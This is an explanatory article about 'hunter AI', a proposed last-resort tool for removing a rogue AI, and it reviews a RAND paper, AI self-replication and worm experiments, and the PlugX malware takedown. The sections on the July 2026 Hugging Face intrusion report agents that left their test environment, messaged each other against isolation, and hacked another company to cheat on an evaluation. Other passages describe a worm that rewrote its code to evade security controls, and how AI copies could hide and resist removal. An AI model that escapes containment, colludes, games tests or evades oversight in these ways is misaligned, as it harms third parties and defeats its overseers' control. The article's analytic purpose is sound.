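# Using hunter AI systems to contain a rogue AI

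## What the RAND paper proposes

A hunter AI is a hypothetical AI system that would spread to computers holding an AI that people can no longer control, and remove it from them. Most AI safety research aims to prevent such a loss of control. Work on hunter AI belongs to a smaller and newer body of research on what governments and companies could do after prevention fails. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has built a hunter AI.

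In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, examines three extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world: nuclear explosions in space whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools built to fight it. His term for a hunter AI is "hunter/killer AI". He calls the analysis preliminary, and the part on AI tools is especially so. It describes what would have to be true for each tool to work in less than three pages, with no experiment, simulation or prototype.

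Vermeer told Joshua Keating, for the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* (January 2026), that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether the options would work or would create as many problems as they solve. He thinks AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, but that lesser losses of control are likely enough to prepare for. He had also helped to rehearse one in an exercise where a simulated committee of the US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report he co-wrote, describes four runs of the exercise.

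### The emergency

Vermeer defines a loss of control as an event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways their developers or users did not intend. A rogue AI is a system responsible for such an event. These definitions are broad enough that a fairly modest accident could satisfy them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, defines loss of control more narrowly, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this narrower definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*.

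Vermeer instead reaches the extreme cases by making two assumptions about the emergency. The first is that the rogue AI is already distributed around the world, or is likely to be soon. The second is that someone has determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being on a broad scale and to the continuity of the US government.

The first assumption rules out simply switching the machine off. Even well-behaved commercial systems run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) put it. A company can still shut down its own servers because it knows where they are, but copies of a rogue AI could be running in dozens of countries on machines whose owners don't know they are hosting it.

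The second assumption sets aside a hard problem. In this scenario, the authorities have noticed the rogue AI and correctly judged how dangerous it is before anyone considers a hunter AI. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, also sets aside detection and verification, but calls both crucial and warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. Any estimate of how well a hunter AI would do under Vermeer's assumptions therefore applies to a case in which these first steps have gone well.

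Vermeer assumes a rogue AI that is deeply connected to key systems, can act in both the digital and the physical world, can survive without human maintainers, and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. Gruetzemacher distinguishes this kind of entrenched, strategically capable system from a swarm of self-copying agents that are individually unsophisticated and hard to eradicate mainly because there are so many of them, on both cloud servers and consumer devices. A hunter AI that could deal with the swarm might still lose to the entrenched system, and Vermeer's doubts about hunter AIs concern the entrenched system.

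### Which measures qualify

Vermeer chose his three measures because each could conceivably have global reach and the United States might feasibly carry it out alone and quickly, without long negotiations with other countries.

These criteria exclude cutting the power to data centers and network segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts so that trouble in one cannot spread to the others, because both are too local. Vermeer also set aside physical strikes on power or computing infrastructure and attacks with high-powered microwaves, because a cursory look suggested that they would be difficult to scale up to the whole world. The criteria also exclude anything nontechnical, including attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. Vermeer still thinks the local and nontechnical measures are likely to be critical parts of an overall strategy, and says that where the authorities can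 identify specific targets, cutting the power to a cluster of data centers would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

Hunter AI is an imperfect fit for the second criterion. The United States already has nuclear warheads, but it could launch a hunter AI at short notice only if somebody had designed, built and tested one before the crisis. Vermeer says that most of the technical requirements for the simpler of his two AI tools cannot yet be determined. Even if the United States acted alone, the program would have to enter computers in other countries. Gruetzemacher notes that responding to an AI entrenched around the world will require either international coordination or violating other nations' sovereignty.

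### Two AI tools

Vermeer classes both of his proposals as "tool AI", by which he means narrow AI whose ability to act on its own has been removed or restricted. The label is a little odd, because a program that spreads from machine to machine and adapts to an opponent's countermeasures acts on its own to a considerable degree, whatever limits its designers put on it. But it does convey that each tool has one job. Digital vermin would use up the processing power, or compute, that the rogue AI needs to run, and a hunter AI would remove the rogue AI itself.

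Vermeer gives each tool three minimum requirements, and they run roughly parallel:

| | Digital vermin | Hunter AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entering machines | Offensive cyber capabilities advanced enough to establish persistence on new systems and run new processes there | The same |
| Facing the rogue AI | Enough self-modification to colonize new computing environments and compete effectively with the rogue AI | Enough capability to disrupt, contain or eradicate the rogue AI, on the assumption that it is adaptable and has significant compute |
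| Human control | Ideally, a built-in kill switch to halt or eradicate the vermin after the crisis | Must ultimately remain under human control or be effectively aligned with humans |

Persistence, in the first row, is a program's ability to stay on a machine through restarts and attempts to remove it.

### Digital vermin: starving the rogue AI

Vermeer credits the concept of digital vermin to Edward Geist, a RAND colleague. Geist had in mind digital organisms that "went feral", jumping from simulations on virtual machines into real computing environments. In Vermeer's version, people would release them on purpose to compete with a rogue AI for compute. He describes the world's computers as an ecosystem in which compute is the food, the rogue AI is a new form of life that is rapidly taking over, and digital vermin are an invasive pest that eats the same food. He also compares them to a fork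 bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until the computer has no capacity left, and to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Digital vermin would copy themselves in a similar way, but would spend the stolen compute on useless calculations.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, present a model that helps estimate how much starvation would achieve, although they built it to study when a population of misaligned agents takes off, not to test a countermeasure. In the simplest version, each agent tries to break into computers and set up more agents there. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, each success adds an average of *κ* new agents, and a fraction *μ* of existing agents is lost each round, then a population of *N* agents can expect to gain *κqN* agents per round and lose *μN*. It therefore grows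 only if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ*. For example, with invented numbers, if each success adds two agents and a tenth of the population is lost each round, the agents must succeed more than 5 percent of the time for the population to grow.

Digital vermin would change both terms of that ratio. By crowding machines, they would leave less room for new agents, which lowers *κ*, and take compute from agents already running, which raises *μ*. If they halved *κ* and doubled *μ*, the success rate that the rogue AI needs would rise from 5 to 20 percent. Crawley and Tanaka also find that when agents collaborate, so that larger groups are better at breaking in, there can be a critical population size below which the population shrinks. If that holds for a rogue AI, the vermin could contain it by pushing the number of copies below that threshold and keeping it there, without starving every copy of compute.

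This extrapolates from what its creators call a toy theory. The theory assumes that compute does not run short, but digital vermin are supposed to make it scarce. The vermin are also a population, so they must gain machines faster than they lose them while the rogue AI tries to remove them. Finally, *N* counts only running agents, and starvation would not affect copies of the rogue AI stored on disk because they need no compute.

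Vermeer's own doubts are mostly about the contest between the digital vermin and the rogue AI. He thinks the first requirement is reasonable to assume, because a rogue AI that has spread around the world presumably has the same ability to break into machines. This shows that such an ability is practical to build, though not that the US government has it. He also assumes that the rogue AI has not inoculated its machines against the vermin. He calls the second requirement uncertain. The vermin would have to evolve quickly enough to evade the rogue AI's attempts to remove them, and a sufficiently capable rogue AI might eradicate them anyway.

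The kill switch is "ideal" rather than essential for two reasons. In a crisis this severe, stopping the rogue AI by any means might take priority over the clean-up. The rogue AI could also find the switch and use it to turn off the vermin. Without a switch, however, nobody could recall the vermin, which would take compute from hospitals and banks as readily as from the rogue AI. Vox compares them to the cane toads introduced to Australia in the 1930s, which had little effect on the beetles they were supposed to eat but killed many other species. Geist has since taken the ecological approach in another direction. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of risk from AI from models of populations and ecosystems.

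### Hunter AI: removing it

A hunter AI would go after the rogue AI directly, on each system where it has spread. The first requirement is the same as for digital vermin, and Vermeer defends that requirement in the same way. The other requirements are more demanding, because a hunter AI has to find and beat a particular opponent, whereas digital vermin can do some good just by being in the way. As Vermeer words it, the second requirement is met if the hunter AI disrupts or contains the rogue AI, so a hunter AI could meet the minimum without achieving its purpose of eradicating the rogue AI.

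A hunter AI can meet the third requirement either by being under human control, so that people can stop or redirect it, or by being effectively aligned with humans, so that it does what people would want even when nobody can stop it. The difference could matter a great deal if an emergency has disrupted communications, because an order to halt may not reach every copy. Vermeer suspects that the second and third requirements may be mutually exclusive, because the limits that keep a hunter AI under control could also leave it too weak to win.

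Vermeer does not explain why control is a "must" for a hunter AI when a kill switch for digital vermin is optional. The argument that a control mechanism gives the rogue AI something to exploit seems to apply to both. The reason is probably that losing control of a hunter AI would be worse. Digital vermin that nobody can recall would be a lasting drain on the world's computers, but a hunter AI that can defeat a rogue AI and that nobody controls could be a second rogue AI.

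Gruetzemacher accepts the idea as one potential solution, stresses that it is hypothetical, and considers when in a response it would be most useful. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment (cutting the rogue AI off from the data centers, networks and power it depends on) from neutralization (eliminating it before anyone lifts those restrictions). Gruetzemacher takes Vermeer to be proposing the AI tools for containment, although Vermeer describes hunter AI as a tool for eradication, which is closer to neutralization. Gruetzemacher expects the tools to be more useful for neutralization, because speed matters most in containment and they cannot immediately cut the rogue AI off from what it runs on. This point seems stronger for hunter AI than for digital vermin, which at least target the compute directly.

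### Vermeer's verdict

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not offer an effective solution to a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Of the three measures, he finds the AI tools "appear relatively more likely to be effective", and they would do less damage to the infrastructure people rely on than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. He gives no probability, however, and he thinks the conditions for the other two measures would be very hard to meet. He also calls the AI tools "highly speculative" and warns that they could have unintended consequences, cause a new loss of control, or have weaknesses that the rogue AI could exploit. Nate Soares, an AI researcher and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions but was even more skeptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

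## Whether a hunter AI could reach and remove every copy

A hunter AI first has to get onto the machines that hold the rogue AI. Vermeer assumes that it could, because if a rogue AI has the skill to get onto those machines, people can presumably build a second program that has it too.

This symmetry argument is reasonable, but getting into a machine takes more than skill. The rogue AI got in through a flaw that it could repair once it had full control. It could also change the passwords and lock out everyone else, including the owner. Vermeer sets this problem aside for digital vermin by assuming that the rogue AI has not inoculated its machines. He doesn't repeat that assumption for hunter AI, where it matters more because a hunter AI has to get into those machines to succeed. Digital vermin that can't get in could still fill up the free machines the rogue AI would have taken next.

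The rogue AI can also skip any computer that is hard to enter and try another, whereas a hunter AI has to enter every computer where a copy is running, so a hunter AI with equal skill would have less success. However, cloud companies could give the hunter AI access to their servers, and software makers could deliver it as an update. It would then need to break in mainly where owners were unable or unwilling to cooperate.

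### Two experiments with self-copying AI

Two experiments from 2026 support the first half of the symmetry argument, that AI can break into machines and copy itself. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of methods for breaking in, but this one used a language model to work out an approach for each machine it encountered. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

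The team released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows systems and small internet-connected devices, and let it run without intervention for seven days each time. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but copies kept retrying the difficult machines until one succeeded. Once it had the published descriptions of flaws that became public after the model's training ended, it also used those flaws to take over machines in 41 of 67 attempts.

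Reaching 62 percent of machines is a success for a worm, but a hunter AI that reached 62 percent of the infected machines would leave the rogue AI running on more than a third of them.

Guan and colleagues also could not trust the worm's logs to show where it had spread, because it sometimes rewrote its own code to get around security controls. They checked the machines independently and put their containment measures outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not interfere. They could do this because they controlled the underlying hardware. A hunter AI would face the same problem, but on a stranger's computer it would not have that control, and it might report that a machine was clean when the rogue AI had only hidden from it.

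In the main runs, the worm's copies used a shared pool of GPUs, so they did not have to carry the language model with them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could copy itself to new machines in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, transferred its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

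That was a demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The rates come from separate tests of a single step, in which each model had to break into one simulated machine and leave a working copy there:

| Model making the attempt | Model it copied | Successes, excluding runs where it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
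| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead, and Claude's 81 percent is the rate at which it copied that model, not itself. Leaving out refusals also makes some models look more successful than they were. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of its 124 runs. Its success rate also fell to 9 percent at the second machine in a chain and 6 percent at the third. But these numbers go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6 percent of its runs.

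Neither experiment came close to reproducing a global rogue AI. Every machine on the worm's network had at least one flaw that the researchers had planted, nothing actively defended the machines, and each machine could reach all the others. Air and colleagues used easy targets with one flaw each and told the model which machine to attack. They think that finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main bottleneck on the real internet. Neither team tested whether its program could survive a determined attempt to remove it, and Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features for persistence and concealment. So the experiments support the part of Vermeer's first requirement about entering machines and running there, but provide little evidence about whether a program could stay there. Ordinary malware has managed to do so for decades, so this is probably not the hardest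 part.

Neither experiment included a hunter. Guan and colleagues propose mostly familiar security measures: watching for the behavior patterns of such worms, using AI to find and patch flaws before a worm exploits them, dividing networks into segments, checking every request for access, and running less unnecessary software. They also suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws, which is the closest they come to a hunter AI. Their worm took about five days to reach half the network because it had to query the language model hundreds of times for each target. Defenders would therefore have longer to respond than they do with a conventional worm, at least until the models run faster.

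A well-patched, segmented network is harder for a rogue AI to enter, but it is also harder for a hunter AI to enter uninvited. Defenders who also wanted to use a hunter AI would have to arrange its access in advance and protect that access from the rogue AI.

### Why coverage matters more than speed

An invented example shows how much the unreachable machines matter. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 10,000 copies. Each day the copies double and a hunter AI then removes 60 percent of them, which multiplies their number by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. After ten days, 10,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 1,070, are left, so the hunter AI is winning.

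Suppose 1,000 of the original 10,000 copies are on machines the hunter AI can't enter, and these copies spread only to other machines it can't enter. The hunter AI reduces the other 9,000 copies to fewer than 1,000. Meanwhile, the protected copies double ten times, to 1,024,000.

This version is harsh because it assumes a million suitable machines out of the hunter AI's reach and a rogue AI that spreads only to those. If new copies instead land at random, and one in ten lands out of reach, the total falls to about 9,100 after two days. It then rises to about 26,000 by the tenth day, when it is growing by 18 percent a day.

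A faster hunter AI would not solve the problem. Even if it removed every copy it could reach each day, about 4,700 would be left after ten days in the random version, and their number would still be growing by 10 percent a day. If it could reach every machine, it would only have to remove slightly more than half of the copies each day to eliminate them all eventually. Real growth would slow as the rogue AI ran out of machines, and nobody knows what the real rates would be. But if the copies it can't reach can replace themselves, removing the others more quickly only delays the rogue AI's spread.

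The example also assumes that a cleaned machine is no easier to infect than any other. Guan and colleagues designed their worm so that surviving copies could retake cleaned machines. A hunter AI would therefore have to remove the rogue AI and also block its way back in, which means making further changes to other people's computers.

It might also be hard to know whether every copy was gone. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) considers what would happen if a state built an AI system to carry out cyberattacks autonomously and then lost control of it. Dubber and Lazar argue that such a system could divide its model among many machines and keep spare copies of each part, so that the network could repair itself after losing a few. Defenders could not be sure they had eliminated it until they had found every fragment,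 and on an internet with billions of vulnerable devices they might never be sure. This is an argument about feasibility rather than an empirical finding. They acknowledge that running a model in pieces over slow, unreliable connections is difficult, although they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

A hunter AI would probably have trouble finding copies even on machines it could enter, despite the size of the files. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and Air and colleagues agree that the transfers are visible in principle. But data centers that work with AI routinely move files this large, and the copies in their study used several transfer methods and different settings. Dubber and Lazar point to past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that the victims did not notice in time.

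### Software sent to remove other software

People have already released one program to hunt another. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which could enter through the same flaw, delete Blaster and try to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia was designed to remove itself after a set date. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks, and it disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy's intranet. The harm came largely from this search, and any hunter AI that spreads by itself would also have to search for machines. Blaster was also an easy target because it left open the flaw it had used.

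The US military's research agency, DARPA, later pursued a more careful version of the idea. Its program Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), announced in 2017, sought to develop autonomous software agents against botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under common control. The agents were meant to enter infected networks through known flaws and disable the malicious software with few side effects, even if the owners did not know about the infection. The program's aims probably make it the nearest thing to a government hunter program, although botnet software is a much weaker opponent than a rogue AI.

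The best-documented recent case, the removal of the PlugX malware, did not require a hunter AI. PlugX lets hackers control Windows computers remotely, and one version, which the FBI attributes to hackers backed by the Chinese government, also spread through USB drives. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over the internet address that this version contacted for orders. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted it over the next six months. The number of infected computers was probably much lower, since a computer's address can change. On a typical day, about 90,000 to 100,000 addresses made contact.

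The infected machines were already contacting a server for instructions, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so the same short reply worked on every machine. Nobody had to break in, and the malware did nothing to block its removal. Neither advantage would exist against a rogue AI that could rewrite itself and had no central server.

The simple command still missed some copies. It cleaned the computer but left PlugX on any infected USB drive, from which it could spread again. SecurityWeek noted that computers with no internet connection would not receive the command. Aimé and Meslay also devised a more thorough method that would clean a USB drive if it was plugged in at the time, but they called it "very intrusive" because it rearranged folders and deleted files on the owner's drive. The campaign mainly used the simpler command. A hunter AI would face the same choice between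 disturbing people's computers less and leaving fewer copies behind, but a missed copy of a rogue AI could do much more harm.

The FBI tested the command in advance and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. It could establish this beforehand because the malware and the command were both fixed. If a rogue AI differed from machine to machine and a hunter AI adapted its methods to match, a test on one machine would reveal much less about the next.

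### Permission and borders

Sekoia could technically have sent the command to every infected machine that contacted its server, but it left the decision to each country's authorities because of the legal implications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 expressed interest in removing the malware, and ten went ahead. French police began an operation in July 2024 aimed at 3,000 infected systems in France (CERT-EU, *Cyber Brief*, 2024).

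The infection had reached more than 170 countries, but governments cleaned machines in only ten, even though the removal method was cheap, the FBI had tested it, and nobody wanted to keep the malware. Governments would presumably move faster against a rogue AI that threatened them all, but they would also have to trust a far more powerful program from another country. In the terms of the worked example, copies could multiply out of reach in every country that refused.

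The United States used search warrants. In the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, from December 2024, an agent relied on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. This rule allows a judge in one federal district to authorize remote searches of computers elsewhere if three conditions hold:

- The government is investigating a violation of a particular part of the federal computer crime law, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5).
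- Somebody has damaged the computers without authorization.
- The computers are in five or more federal districts.

The FBI treated the malware as evidence and an instrument of the crime, so deleting it counted as part of a seizure. The Department of Justice (2021) had used the same rule when it sought permission to remove hackers' tools from Microsoft email servers in the United States.

The FBI obtained nine PlugX warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, each lasting 14 days. The warrants covered only computers in the United States, so the FBI and the French police first had each machine report its address, then sent the deletion command only to the American ones. The FBI also asked the judge for permission to delay telling the owners, because publicity might have led the hackers to change the malware. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according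 to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* (2025). At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but the share of infected machines that were cleaned can't be calculated from that figure, because one machine may use several addresses over time.

This legal route would suit a hunter AI poorly. The rule covers computers that somebody has already damaged, so it might not allow a hunter AI to pass through clean machines on its way to infected ones. The offense the FBI cited also requires a person who knowingly transmits a program and intentionally causes damage. If a rogue AI escaped by accident and spread by itself, it might be unclear whether anyone had committed that offense, and so whether a judge could issue the warrant. The military or intelligence agencies might have other powers in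 an emergency, but the PlugX case did not test them.

It was also slow. Eleven months passed between Sekoia's takeover of the server and the first American warrant, and the American operation then ran for another four months. Agreements prepared in advance could make this much faster. Without them, a government facing a rogue AI that doubled every day would have to either wait for permission while the AI spread or send a hunter AI into other countries' computers without permission.

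## Whether a hunter AI could be both strong enough and under control

Even with permission to enter every infected machine, a hunter AI would have to defeat the rogue AI there without becoming a danger itself.

### Why strength and control may conflict

Vermeer suspects that a hunter AI could not be both strong enough and under control. He reasons that a hunter AI is unlikely to beat an opponent that acts freely unless it has similar independence. He also assumes, without saying so, that the more independently an AI acts, the less control people have over it. If both premises are true, a hunter AI strong enough to win will be beyond people's control.

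The first premise is most convincing where speed matters. If a hunter AI had to ask a person before each step, the rogue AI could make many moves while the hunter waited. People could approve a plan in advance, but an adaptable opponent would soon do something the plan didn't cover. Limits on where the hunter AI could act would also help the rogue AI. If the hunter AI had orders not to disturb hospital computers, for example, the rogue AI could retreat to them.

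Still, a hunter AI might not need every kind of independence that the rogue AI has. The premise only supports letting it choose its own methods on each machine. People could still decide which program it hunts, in which countries and for how long.

A hunter AI's job could make it harder to control. The rogue AI would try to delete the hunter AI, so the hunter AI would have to be good at resisting removal, and the same skills could help it resist its operators. Axios reported in September 2026 that researchers did not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

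Even together, the premises don't quite make the two requirements incompatible. A hunter AI that is effectively aligned with humans would meet the third requirement without being under anyone's control, but people would have to be confident of its alignment before releasing it against an opponent unlike any it had faced in testing.

The argument also makes it harder to call a hunter AI a "tool AI", a label that implies restricted independence. If Vermeer's first premise is right, a hunter AI restricted enough to fit the label would probably lose to the rogue AI. He suggests that a second AI could supervise the hunter AI, but warns that the resulting restrictions might leave the hunter unable to compete.

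### The Hugging Face intrusion

An incident in July 2026 partly tested these ideas. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Agents running on those models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

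Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI in its defense. A language model that sorts security alerts helped flag the intrusion. AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

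Hugging Face first tried the analysis with leading models hosted by other companies. This meant submitting many real attack commands, and the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

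This was a small example of the conflict between strength and control. Restrictions meant to make the hosted models safer also made them useless to the defenders, while the intruders weren't bound by any usage policy. But Hugging Face didn't have to give its replacement model much independence, because the model analyzed logs and people decided what to do about the findings. A hunter AI would have to act on its findings itself, on strangers' computers.

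People also removed the intruders, by rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing the credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits mass replacement of credentials, infrastructure designed for replacement rather than repair, and the AI-assisted timeline. The intruders rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could respond so thoroughly because it owned the systems and could wipe them without asking anyone.

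It is unclear how much of the credit the defenders deserve. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the researchers had identified. The agents had also found little that would help them cheat. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own models until July 20, when it stopped the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

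OpenAI also had trouble shutting down all the models. Its technical report on the incident says the company had reportedly shut down all work involving the main model's family by July 23, but then found another version and shut it down on July 29. A hunter AI could easily miss a version on somebody else's computers, since OpenAI missed one on its own.

The incident supports using AI to detect and analyze an attack, but it provides little evidence about whether a hunter AI could defeat a rogue one, because no defending AI tried to remove the agents. The agents were also pursuing a test score rather than their own survival, and OpenAI could end them by stopping the tests, which would not work on Vermeer's rogue AI.

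Experts disagree about whether the agents were "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said they had not gone rogue because they did what OpenAI asked, though by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought the word fit because the behavior was clearly unintended, even if the agents had no malicious goals. Vermeer's definition supports Hobbhahn's view because it depends on intention and control rather than malice. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway, which also supports his view.

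*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers consider the OpenAI incident the first real-world loss of control. The incident fits the International AI Safety Report's narrower definition less well, because OpenAI regained control without extreme difficulty.

The incident also provides some evidence that independence weakens control. OpenAI had trained the model that did most of the damage to keep going on difficult tasks and to work with other agents, and its investigation found that both traits contributed. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and OpenAI believes the unauthorized messages came from training the model for teamwork. This is only one case, and the reduced safeguards also contributed, but the traits that made these agents effective also made them harder to control. A hunter AI would need the same traits to keep attacking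 a well-defended machine and to coordinate its copies.

### Whether its builders would already have solved the problem

The conflict between strength and control suggests another objection, which is not part of Vermeer's argument but can be inferred from it. If people can build an AI as capable as the rogue AI and keep it under control, they seem to have already solved the problem that produced the rogue AI. If they can't, the hunter AI might go rogue too. Either way, a hunter AI looks like a poor backup plan, because it depends on the same ability to control AI that failed with the rogue AI.

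One reply is that a solution can exist without everybody using it. The rogue AI might come from a careless developer and the hunter AI from a careful one. The Hugging Face incident shows that even a single company can have safeguards and not apply them to all its systems. OpenAI later tested the instructions and surrounding software used in the public version of ChatGPT, and found that they could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. OpenAI had those safeguards in July but had not applied them to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

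A hundredfold improvement might not be enough for a hunter AI, however, because there could be many copies of it. If each of 10,000 copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its orders, about ten will do so. If safeguards make this 100 times less likely for each copy, the chance that at least one exceeds its orders is still 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent.

These invented numbers are also based on the assumption that each copy acts independently, but the agents in July influenced one another. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the main phase of the attack joined in. Some of OpenAI's other safeguards would be useless for a hunter AI because they block the high-risk hacking it would have to do.

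Another reply is that a hunter AI is easier to control than a general-purpose AI because its job is limited. People might have to control it for only a few weeks and for one purpose, whereas a general-purpose AI has to behave well in every situation its users put it in. But during those weeks, a capable rogue AI would be trying to break the controls. The objection is also weaker if the hunter AI can be less capable than the rogue AI and still win because it has more resources.

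### The compute advantage

Vermeer thinks extra compute might make up for the restrictions that keep a hunter AI under control, provided that an AI's capability depends in practice on how much compute it has. A hunter AI could have whole data centers set aside for it, whereas a rogue AI might have to find compute on scattered devices and overcome their defenses to use it.

That condition has some support. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to operate within the limits of computation and physics. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents mainly responsible used extremely large amounts of reasoning, and OpenAI found that pooling their compute and discoveries let them achieve far more than any one agent could have. But compute was not the whole explanation, since the main model was comparable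 in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller role. Differences in training probably mattered as well.

Vermeer's comparison also assumes that the rogue AI has not taken over data centers of its own. This is hard to reconcile with his second requirement, in which the hunter AI faces an opponent with "significant computing resources". The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to find computing power, because they ran on OpenAI's computers from the start. On July 19, agents from a separate test, running on a different model, gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. This shows that a data center's owner can lose control of part of it, but not that the agents could have seized the chips that run the models, because the cluster supported the virtual machines used in testing.

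A rogue AI inside a large data center would have plenty of compute, but the owner might be able to turn it off. A hunter AI's compute advantage therefore matters most against a rogue AI scattered across ordinary devices, where the difficulty is reaching every copy. More compute could help the hunter AI find ways into those devices, but it would not reconnect an offline computer or secure a government's permission for access. The hunter AI's copies would also need a connection to their data center to use its compute, and a rogue AI in control of a machine could cut that connection.

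### Teaching AI to attack without releasing it

Defenders could also get around the conflict between strength and control by separating the AI that knows how to attack from the AI they deploy. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need AI with offensive skill because attackers will have it anyway. Guardrails on commercial models don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model and removes its restrictions. Attackers can also tolerate many failures, because an AI can try thousands of targets cheaply and needs to succeed against only a few.

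Zhuo and colleagues want to confine offensive agents to isolated test networks, where people can record everything they do. The agents would find flaws there, and developers would use the results to build separate agents that could only detect attacks, analyze them and repair software. Only these defensive agents would operate outside the test networks, so the argument supports hunter AI less than it first appears to.

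This arrangement would keep the most dangerous abilities where people have the most control. But a defensive agent could not force its way into a machine that a rogue AI had locked. It could protect clean machines and repair infected ones whose owners could still let it in, much as Hugging Face's staff did in July. For the remaining machines, somebody would have to release the offensive agent or find another way to shut them down.

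### The dangers of a hunter AI

A hunter AI could do a great deal of harm while still under control if it mistook healthy systems for infected ones. In the Hugging Face case, the agents left behind code from their test that looked exactly like real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell this code from real rootkits. A hospital or water company might not have clean copies ready if a hunter AI wiped its machines.

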